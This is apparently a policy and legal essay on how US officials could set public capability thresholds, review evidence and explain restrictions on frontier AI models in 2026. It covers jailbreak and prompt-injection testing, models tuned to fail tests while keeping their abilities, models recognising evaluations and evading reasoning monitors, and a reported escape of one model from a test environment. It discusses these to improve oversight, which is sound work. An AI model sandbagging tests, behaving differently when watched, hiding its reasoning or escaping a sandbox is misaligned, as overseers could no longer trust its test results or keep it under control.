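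The controls on AI chips failed because a manufacturer designed products around them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that rate cut to 400. A year later the department dropped the data rate from its criteria, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. In April 2025 officials ended up giving instructions to one company, telling Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well.

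These cases are good evidence that a government can publish a threshold without revealing its methods. They also suggest that the threshold needs frequent revision and should measure something a company can't reduce without making the product less dangerous. The comparison with AI is limited, because anyone can read a key length or a data rate off a specification sheet. Training compute is somewhat similar, but hacking ability isn't, so the precedents support a public compute screen more strongly than a public capability score.

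### What a capability criterion would have to state

The phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" in the 2026 order gives a developer very little help in working out whether a model is covered. A more useful criterion might cover any model that writes working exploits for at least 20 out of 100 recently discovered software flaws, with its safeguards switched off and $1,000 of computing per attempt, when no publicly available model manages more than 10. The numbers are only illustrative, but a developer needs the criterion to specify the task, the test conditions, the threshold and the comparison with public models.

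The criterion names a task and specifies that the model must do it without an expert's help. It also gives a score and the conditions for reaching it. A model that thinks for longer does better, so a score of 20 means little unless the developer knows how much computing power the testers allowed.

It also compares the model with others that people can already use. Officials would use this comparison to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what available models already pose. The government would have to say whether foreign open models count and what it compares, since officials and Anthropic used different comparisons in the June dispute over Fable 5.

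Comparing new models only with existing ones would be risky, however, because a series of small increases in danger could lead to a very dangerous model without any single release exceeding the threshold. A fixed upper limit that applies regardless of what else is on the market would prevent this.

Finally, the criterion needs a date for its next revision. California's technology department has to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but the legislature still has to pass them. If training runs double in size every six months, they quadruple between annual reviews. An agency could update the definitions faster than the legislature. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo call for a capable body to update coverage regularly, and Bommasani and colleagues add that officials should be able to replace the measure as well as the number. NTIA also recommends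 that the government prepare a set of possible responses for each threshold, so that developers have some idea of what happens if they cross it.

### Adversaries and models tuned to pass

A hostile government would learn little from this sample criterion, since it surely knows already that American officials worry about AI-written exploits. Bommasani and colleagues think that developers and governments can publish general details about risks without harming security, especially when other models have already demonstrated those risks. They would handle specific vulnerabilities much more carefully. A list of the 100 flaws would help attackers, and a criterion about a little-known method of attack could reveal the method. Officials could instead publish a broader category and keep the exact task secret, though this would make the result harder for developers to predict.

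Tuning to get under the line is a more serious problem, as Nvidia's chips show. The criterion works if a developer does so by actually removing a model's hacking ability, but not if the developer tunes the model to fail the test while keeping that ability. Keeping the tasks secret helps only if the testers can bring out abilities that a developer has hidden.

The public compute screen also reduces developers' incentive to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities. If coverage depended only on capability, a developer that never tested its model for hacking ability might never find out that the model was covered. Under the screen, a model that meets the compute criterion goes to the government's testers even if its developer hasn't tested it.

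Keeping the criteria secret does little to stop the largest developers from tuning their models to stay below the threshold. The 2026 order lets officials share their assessments with developers, who could work out roughly where the threshold is after a few reviews. Outside researchers would not have that information, so they could not notice if one company's models repeatedly fell just below it.

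## Technical review of the evidence

A published criterion is little use unless someone competent checks whether a model meets it. Reviewers could take six steps between the first report of a danger and the decision: receive the report, reproduce its findings, rate the severity, compare the model with others, get the developer's reply, and write an opinion. US government testers already do much of this when they evaluate Chinese models. If they did it for the jailbreak behind the June order, officials have not published the results.

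### From the first report to a written opinion

Anyone who finds a dangerous flaw should know which office to tell. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the contact for Amazon's concerns, although he does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, adds that the officials who heard about the jailbreak had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. A technical office would record the exact model version, the settings and the full transcripts, and send them to the developer the same day. It would also record who made the report and what they stand to gain. If the finding arrives by phone, officials have only a summary, possibly from someone who did not run the test, and nothing to give a second tester.

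The second tester should try to reproduce the result independently. Small differences in set-up can change a score, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows for an open model from a Chinese developer. The model's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that its copy of the model was working properly. Officials who act before a result has been independently reproduced may be relying on a mistake, or on a flaw that the developer has already fixed.

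To assess a jailbreak, the tester needs three scores on the same tasks: with the safeguards off, with them on, and with them on while using the jailbreak. Suppose a model completes 20 of 40 hacking tasks with its safeguards off and none with them on. If it completes 2 with the jailbreak, the jailbreak has restored a tenth of the ability the safeguards blocked. If it completes 18, the safeguards have practically failed for this kind of task.

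A severity rating should measure what an attacker gains, because a model's answer to a forbidden question may be useless. Public jailbreaks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 often made its answers less detailed. To test hacking ability, CAISI uses ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target.

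The stages a model reaches in a test matter more than its total score. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached the final stage in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. Without that detail, its total score of 32 per cent sounds fairly alarming. Similarly, without a severity rating for jailbreaks, officials may treat every one as an emergency or, since every model has some, stop paying attention to them.

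Reviewers measure marginal risk by comparing a model with others. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes results for open and closed models on the same hacking tasks, which help officials judge what attackers can already get for free. But one test is not enough. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Anthropic's Mythos, scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41. On a set of puzzles in which a model breaks into practice systems, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, by 70.5 to 65.6, though a gap that small could be chance. A standard such as "Mythos level", which an official used in June, therefore needs a named test.

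CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is, to combine results from different tests. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that had an even chance would then solve it about ten times out of eleven. The estimate for Kimi K3 has a wider margin of error than the others because it comes from a single test. If officials don't compare models, they can ban one product while another with the same ability stays on sale.

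The developer should then have a short, fixed time to reply, perhaps 24 hours in an emergency. It knows how its safeguards fit together, what its logs show and whether a fix is ready. Without a reply, clear errors can go uncorrected for months, as the Pentagon's claim about backdoor access to Claude did. The developer also has a strong incentive to play the finding down, so reviewers should test its claims. The GLM-5.2 report has a good format for this, with the developer's claims next to CAISI's results. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that the model could not have seen in training.

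Finally, the reviewers write an opinion that covers only the facts: whether the finding holds, how severe it is, what it adds beyond what other models can already do, and how sure they are. The official who decides also has to weigh lost business, foreign relations and the needs of defenders, but testers are no better than anyone else at judging these. The reviewers should finish and date the opinion before the decision, or outsiders will reasonably suspect that they wrote it to support the decision.

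Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director both sets the classified standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch errors.

Reviewers who rely on secret evidence can still show where they relied on it. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it tried to mark each conclusion that depended on internal documents, written answers or interviews with staff (METR, 2025). Reviewers of classified evidence could do the same, so that readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

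### What test results can and cannot show

When testers find nothing, statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much that proves.

If testers make 300 independent attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 1 per cent, but they cannot say that it is zero. At a rate of 1 per cent, 300 failures in a row would occur only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The rule of three gives this upper limit as roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at a 1 per cent success rate has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

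Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits in 41 tasks. By the same rule, its true success rate could still be about 7 per cent, if those tasks are typical of the flaws attackers would try.

The rule assumes that the attempts are independent, but 300 rewordings of one prompt are closer to a single attempt. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't learn, which is rarely true. CAISI tested whether hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents could take control of GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent. None of the public attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 held up less well than American closed models against an automated system that kept searching for attacks tailored to the model being tested. When a result is reassuring, officials should ask whether it came from a test with public attacks or one with tailored attacks.

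Comparisons between models need the same care. Suppose that testers plant 20 flaws in a program, and a new model finds 12 of them while a public model finds 11. This shows little marginal risk, and keeping the new model off the market would take very little away from attackers. But 20 flaws make a small test:

| Flaws planted | New model finds | Public model finds | Plausible difference in success rate (95 per cent) |
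|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 11 | −26 to +36 percentage points |
| 200 | 120 | 110 | −5 to +15 percentage points |

The smaller test gives officials no grounds for a restriction, but it doesn't prove that the models are equal. Officials should also look at the flaw that only the new model found. If that flaw was much harder to find than the others, the new model may have an ability that the totals don't show.

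These margins cover only random variation. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. Two weeks later, the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI gave the same model 24 per cent. The gap is nearly three times the stated margin and probably comes from different settings. A threshold of 22 per cent would have covered the model based on the second score but not the first.

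A test can also be much easier than the real task. The two institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the task in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it is inside them, but noted that the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately included. Ten attempts is also a very small sample, and one success is compatible with any true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

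Hacking tests have a clear result, because the exploit either runs or it doesn't. But in chemistry and biology, officials mostly want to know about uplift, meaning how much a model helps a person do what they couldn't already do. CAISI's first benchmark with the company Scale AI, DualChem, asks models 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 models averaged roughly 50 per cent accuracy and that the best reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous. A correct answer may not be enough for a novice to make a weapon, because they may be unable to follow it in a laboratory.

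The direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts rules for such trials from medicine, economics and psychology, and adds requirements on transparency and repeatability. Trials need volunteers and take time, so they suit a routine review before release much better than an emergency.

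Methods for evaluating AI models are still at an early stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. NIST invites comments until February 22 on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed methods of evaluation. The lack of settled methods is a good reason for reviewers to publish the ones they use, but it does little to justify officials deciding without any tests.

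### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use, an assumption that became weaker in 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi in November, reports more signs that the model detected when OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests it was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

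Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave in only 1 per cent of cases. Recognition also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 tests but recognises 270 of them, only the other 30 are informative, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent on its rate of misbehaviour, instead of 1 per cent.

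When a model recognises that it is being tested, this mostly weakens results that clear it. Positive findings still stand, because a working exploit works whether or not the model recognised the test. Officials would go too far if they dismissed every favourable result because no developer can prove that its model wasn't pretending. It would be better to ask reviewers to estimate how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Reviewers can compare its behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in tasks copied from real work, and check both against logs of actual use. Reading the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested also helps, but the British findings make it risky to rely on that alone.

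### Who could review the evidence

The obvious candidates have different strengths, and none of them is strong on everything.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Access to models | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong but small technical staff | Part of the Commerce Department, with no statute to protect it | Voluntary agreements with developers | Subject to political approval, by press accounts |
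| NSA | Hacking and foreign intelligence | Makes the final decision itself | Models submitted under the order, plus classified evidence | Benchmark is classified |
| UK AISI | Larger staff, strong on hacking and safeguards | Independent of Washington, but part of the British government | Voluntary, and a US export order can end it | Publishes regularly |
| METR and other private evaluators | Autonomous behaviour and company safeguards | Outside government, but dependent on developers for access | Very deep at some companies, by consent | Own reports, with redactions |

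CAISI is the natural choice for reproducing and comparing findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says it is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on OpenAI's models. In May, CAISI made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the department soon took down the web page about the three new agreements. Transformer says the department gave no explanation.

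CAISI has little money. Transformer puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. Its British counterpart has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press counts only the $10 million and gives the ratio as one to eight. Both ratios imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million. Capacity matters a great deal if a review has a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about an OpenAI proposal that would let a developer release its model if CAISI didn't finish in time. Under such a rule, models would be cleared by default if CAISI had too few staff to meet the deadline.

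CAISI's independence is a bigger problem than its budget. In April, the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. According to Transformer, people attributed the removal partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST has been filling in since. By late October, the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people argue that this arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money, but it would also make it harder for testers to deliver an unwelcome result.

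Nobody in government has to listen to CAISI. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, with little effect on the decision. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that CAISI is independent of industry, because it relies on voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

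Press accounts differ on how far officials have restricted the centre's publishing. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. But CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 date from July, and its draft on measuring uplift came out in late November. The pause seems not to have applied to some work on Chinese models and on methods.

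CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones and had security and censorship problems. That November it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to then, and in April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship, although the administration's own AI plan directs it to study this.

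These reports use American models mainly for comparison. When CAISI tests an American model as the main subject, the public usually learns the result from the developer, if at all. This is a very poor basis for judging an executive action, because the developer can quote only the favourable parts and the government can stay silent.

The National Security Agency knows more than anyone else on the list about how hostile states break into computers, and it can compare a jailbreak with methods it has seen in use. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray call it significant that the order puts an intelligence agency in the lead, because the agency's criteria do not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. They add that foreign developers may not want to give a model to an American spy agency. The think tank IAPS's list of the officials involved at each stage shows that the government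 consults NIST, a civilian agency, on the benchmark and the threshold, but it does not name NIST among those who help decide whether a particular model is covered.

The UK AI Security Institute has the best public record. Transformer notes that the documents published with GPT-5.6 and with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found some and reported them privately. The British institute has no regulatory powers, and Washington is unlikely to base a national security decision on a foreign agency's opinion. The institute would be more useful as a second laboratory that checks American results, and it has already worked with CAISI on a joint evaluation of Kimi K3.

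Private evaluators gained much better access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which confidential details METR could publish. Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

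There is some evidence that this access does not make reviewers lenient. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published a review of the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version. The review is good evidence that METR is independent, and it also shows how much redactions can hide.

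Funding is less of a problem for METR than for the government. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly five times CAISI's funding for the year. According to Hatheway, it also gets computing credits from the laboratories it works with. METR's more serious weakness is that a company can withdraw its consent to an evaluation. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to write a report that would stop a release, and a government could not rely on access that might end during a dispute.

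Outside testers must also secure what they receive. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Khanna's letter describes how Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment onto the open internet in August.

Another option is to pay outside reviewers with public money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest on tests by companies or assessors they choose, and proposes a clearinghouse to fund and accredit independent assessors. This overlooks the government institutes but is true of most private audits. In its October article, the Federation suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie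 Mellon. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and take no money from the developers they would assess.

Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. But the Defense Department, which spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic, would choose the centres and already has contracts with them. A centre that depends on those contracts would be independent of AI companies but not of the government, and a company under an order would care most about independence from the government.

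### Standing review bodies in other fields

Other regulators have dealt with this problem through permanent expert panels, set up by law, that advise in public but do not decide. The oldest of the three American examples here, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews nuclear reactors. In 1956 it doubted there was enough information to show that a new type of reactor could run safely near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission approved construction anyway and did not publish the committee's report. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and making its reports on licence applications public, except for classified parts. The reactor's core partly melted in 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant flow.

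The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has up to 15 members, who serve four-year terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints them and can reject their advice, but the advice has to be on the public record. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. He could shrink the committee by order but not abolish it, because it is required by law. This gives it more protection than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has.

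The Food and Drug Administration appoints the members of its drug advisory committees. The committees usually meet in public, discuss documents that anyone can read, and vote. The agency may decide differently, but the official responsible must document the reasons. In November 2020, ten of the eleven voting members of one committee voted against accepting the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the next June, based instead on its effect on deposits in the brain, and three members resigned. The public could see that the agency had overruled its experts and on which question.

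The pesticide panel has the most useful design for AI. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency chooses its seven members, but only from people nominated by the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, which makes it harder to appoint a compliant panel. Before cancelling a pesticide's registration, the agency normally has to ask the panel about the effects on health and the environment, and it publishes the panel's comments and its own response. In an emergency, the agency can suspend a pesticide immediately, but it must promptly send the suspension to the panel for comment.

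An AI panel would face some problems that these bodies mostly don't. Many of the best experts work for the laboratories or own shares in them, so the government would have to publish their interests and bar them from cases about their employer or its competitors. Some members would need security clearances, and the panel might have to put part of its opinion in a classified annex. It would also have to work in days, while reactor reviews take months. The pesticide rule for emergencies would suit this short deadline well. Under a similar rule, Lutnick could still have restricted Fable 5 on the evening of June 12, but he would have had to send Amazon's report and the government's tests to the panel promptly afterwards.

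## Notice and written reasons

A technical opinion helps only the people who can read it. In June, Anthropic received a letter that stated a legal conclusion without the facts behind it, and the public received nothing. Duties to give notice and a statement of reasons would have prevented this. Notice means that officials tell a company what they plan to do, show it the evidence and let it answer. A statement of reasons is a written account of the facts, the standard and the reasoning behind a decision.

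### What written reasons are for

A developer needs reasons that describe the flaw so that it can fix the problem or show that officials have made a mistake. Its customers want to know how long they will be without the model, and its competitors want to know whether they will face similar action. In June, Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps needed to address it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness.

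Judges need reasons because American courts can normally uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time, not on grounds its lawyers offer later.

Written reasons also constrain later decisions, but only to a limited extent. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), DJI, a Chinese drone maker, complained that the Pentagon had listed it as a "Chinese military company" without explaining why it left out Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI considered similar. Judge Bradley Garcia, writing for the D.C. Circuit, replied that an agency has to explain a departure from a position it has already taken, but does not have to investigate every comparable company before it acts against one. On that reasoning, Anthropic would have had a weak argument in pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, unless Commerce had examined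 GPT-5.5 and decided not to act against it. Officials have more freedom in later decisions if they never record a position, which may be one reason they like phone calls and short letters.

### What a statement should contain

De Mooy asks for a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard, with narrow redactions and a specified path out of the restriction. A full statement would have five parts:

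1. The power used, down to the section of the statute or regulation.
2. The facts found, including who tested the model, how sure they are and what the developer said in reply.
3. The standard applied, and how the facts meet it.
4. Why lesser measures would fail.
5. What would end the restriction.

The written reasons must include facts that weigh against the decision. Before the February ban, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from the company before March 2. An honest statement of reasons would have had to explain what changed. The government's lawyers also repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the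 ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security users, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon this during the contract talks.

Officials in a hurry are most likely to skip the fourth part, because the broadest order is the quickest to write. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had a legal duty to look for less intrusive measures and could simply have declined to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). For a model on public sale, less intrusive measures include blocking one type of request, suspending suspicious accounts and limiting risky functions to verified customers.

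American export rules already require most of this list, but at a different stage. When BIS intends to refuse a licence application, it must tell the applicant the legal basis, the specific considerations as far as national security allows, and any changes that would lead it to reconsider (15 CFR 750.6). The applicant then has 20 days to respond. BIS has no such duty when it sends the letter that creates the licence requirement. A company applying to export a single machine can therefore be entitled to a fuller explanation than Anthropic was when it lost two products. BIS's existing duty to explain intended refusals also suggests that it could explain these letters without much difficulty.

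### How US courts treat thin reasons

The general rule comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety. The Reagan administration had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it expected carmakers to fit belts that people could easily detach. It had not considered requiring airbags alone, and the Court held the decision unlawful. An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its decision is also unlawful if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

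Courts relax this rule in national security cases, but they have not dropped it. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, as a Communist Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. The Pentagon gave no explanation, and Xiaomi lost about $10 billion in market value in roughly a month. After Xiaomi sued, the Pentagon produced a two-page memorandum citing two facts from the company's annual report: Xiaomi was investing in 5G and artificial intelligence, and its chief executive had won a state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

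In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the memorandum misquoted the statute, listed the two facts and declared that Xiaomi met the criteria without explaining how the facts supported that conclusion. The facts were also weak. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the makers of an infant formula and a well-known chili sauce. The court blocked the listing in March, and in May the Pentagon agreed to an order that ended it.

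Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, won a similar case that spring. The Pentagon had first listed it under a misspelled name. In *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras (2021) found that the Pentagon's three-page memorandum rested on five facts, all public and apparently taken from news articles or the company's website. The Pentagon had also written of a "potential affiliation" with Chinese police surveillance, when the statute required an actual one. Luokung dropped its suit in June 2021, after a new executive order let Americans buy its shares again, according to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*.

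These rulings have limits as precedents for a duty to explain. Contreras decided both cases at a preliminary stage and relied heavily on his narrow reading of "affiliated with". In *Luokung* he did not decide whether the explanation was adequate, because he found the evidence too weak either way. Congress has since replaced that list with a new one and defined the term more broadly, but in 2024 it told the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company it lists.

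The Pentagon can try to satisfy that duty with a single sentence. In June 2026 it listed WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers. It stated in one published sentence that WuXi was indirectly owned by one Chinese state body and indirectly affiliated with another and with the army. Its reasoning was in an internal report of about 20 pages. WuXi had requested the reasons under the Freedom of Information Act and had disputed the three claims in writing, but it saw the report only after it sued.

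The report relied on a 5.32 per cent stake held through a state-linked fund, on studies with certain universities and on one study with a military hospital. In August, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), and Ropes & Gray (2026) note that the judge found all three rationales factually deficient. By then customers had cancelled contracts. A law that requires "a justification" without listing its parts evidently gives an agency a lot of room to state only its conclusion.

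In DJI's case the Pentagon had written a fuller report but blacked out its whole explanation for finding that the company contributes to China's defence industry. The trial judge upheld the finding anyway, using facts from other parts of the report. Garcia held that judges may not do this, because nobody could tell whether the Pentagon had relied on those facts. He sent the question back to the trial court, which can read the secret version. But he upheld another finding against DJI based largely on one news article about Chinese subsidies. Courts in security cases accept fairly modest evidence, as long as the agency relied on it and explained how.

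### Seeing the evidence before the decision

The constitutional guarantee of due process gives companies a separate right to see and answer the evidence. The leading case, *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), concerned Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, which had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, decided that the purchase threatened national security, and the President then ordered Ralls to sell. Neither the committee nor the President had shown Ralls the evidence.

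Judge Henderson, who later dissented in the Anthropic case, wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion. According to the National Law Review, she held that Ralls was entitled at least to learn of the official action, see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it. JD Supra notes that the government could still withhold classified material and that Ralls gained no right to challenge the final decision itself.

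The D.C. Circuit applied *Ralls* to the Pentagon's list in August 2026. Hesai, a Chinese maker of sensors for self-driving cars, had received neither the evidence nor a chance to reply before the Pentagon listed it again in 2024. The Pentagon argued that advance notice might let companies hide their ties to foreign governments. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that national security does not by itself excuse delaying notice. Officials have to show why notifying the particular company would do harm, and Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list. He also refused to treat the error as harmless, because no one could know what Hesai would have said. Although he ruled for Hesai, he left the listing in force while the Pentagon repeated the process.

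Five weeks later a different panel of the same court excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic advance notice. One can reconcile the two rulings, because Anthropic got to answer the Pentagon's evidence afterwards and Hegseth then decided whether to keep the designation. Garcia recorded no such reconsideration in Hesai's case. Still, *Hesai* has the better reasoning on when the lack of a hearing is harmless.

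### The gap in export control law

Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic could not have used the *State Farm* rule to challenge the June letter, no matter how little the letter explained.

The exemption should not affect *Ralls*, which rests on the Constitution. The court heard the due process claim even though the takeover statute said that the President's actions were not "subject to judicial review". An AI developer would first have to show that officials had taken away something the Constitution protects. Ralls could do so because it had already bought its wind farms. Hesai could point to a damaging public label combined with automatic exclusion from government contracts. DJI argued only that its listing had shut it out of its trade, and it lost because by its own account it still led the market.

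Anthropic's position in June was in between. Lutnick's letter was private and did not bar the company from government contracts, and the Supreme Court held more than a century ago that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. But the letter applied to Anthropic's own employees in the United States and in practice ended its domestic sales of the two models. A due process claim would have been plausible but uncertain. If it had succeeded, Anthropic would have gained access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, but no ruling on whether Commerce's reasons were good.

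### Ways of handling secret evidence

Officials can explain a decision that relies on secret evidence in several ways, and they can combine them.

The simplest option is an unclassified summary that leaves out the source and method but gives the company enough detail to respond. A developer told that "a foreign military unit used at least six accounts between March and May to write exploits" can search its logs, whereas "we have intelligence about misuse" gives it nothing to look for. In a case about an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, the Ninth Circuit held that the department should have considered providing a summary or giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance. This ruling had little practical effect for the charity because the court thought the result would have been the same.

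A redacted decision takes less work, since officials write one document and black out the sensitive passages. Readers can also see where the gaps are. But as DJI's case shows, officials can black out the only passage that matters. Requiring a summary of every redacted finding would help.

A judge can also read the secret material alone, as Congress expressly allowed for the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The judge can then check whether the evidence exists and supports the finding. But a judge who hears only one side may not notice what is missing, especially in a technical case. If testers wrote in a classified report that a jailbreak produced 30 exploits, an engineer would immediately ask whether the same prompts worked on other models. Few judges would know to ask that, so the judge would need an independent expert with a security clearance.

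Cleared counsel, lawyers who hold security clearances, can ask those questions. They read the material and argue for the company, usually without telling it what the material says. Britain uses special advocates this way in some terrorism and immigration cases. Once they have seen the secret evidence, they generally cannot talk freely to the person they represent, which makes it hard to challenge facts that only the client understands. In the DJI case, Garcia left it to the trial court to decide whether the company or its lawyers should have some access.

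Unlike a Chinese drone maker, large American AI developers can have staff who hold security clearances. Anthropic's facility clearance allowed it to support classified projects. If the company itself was not under suspicion, officials who trusted its engineers with classified work could have shown a few of them a classified test report about their own model, and the engineers could have replied in a classified document. This would probably have been faster and much more useful than finding a lawyer.

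### How much has to stay secret

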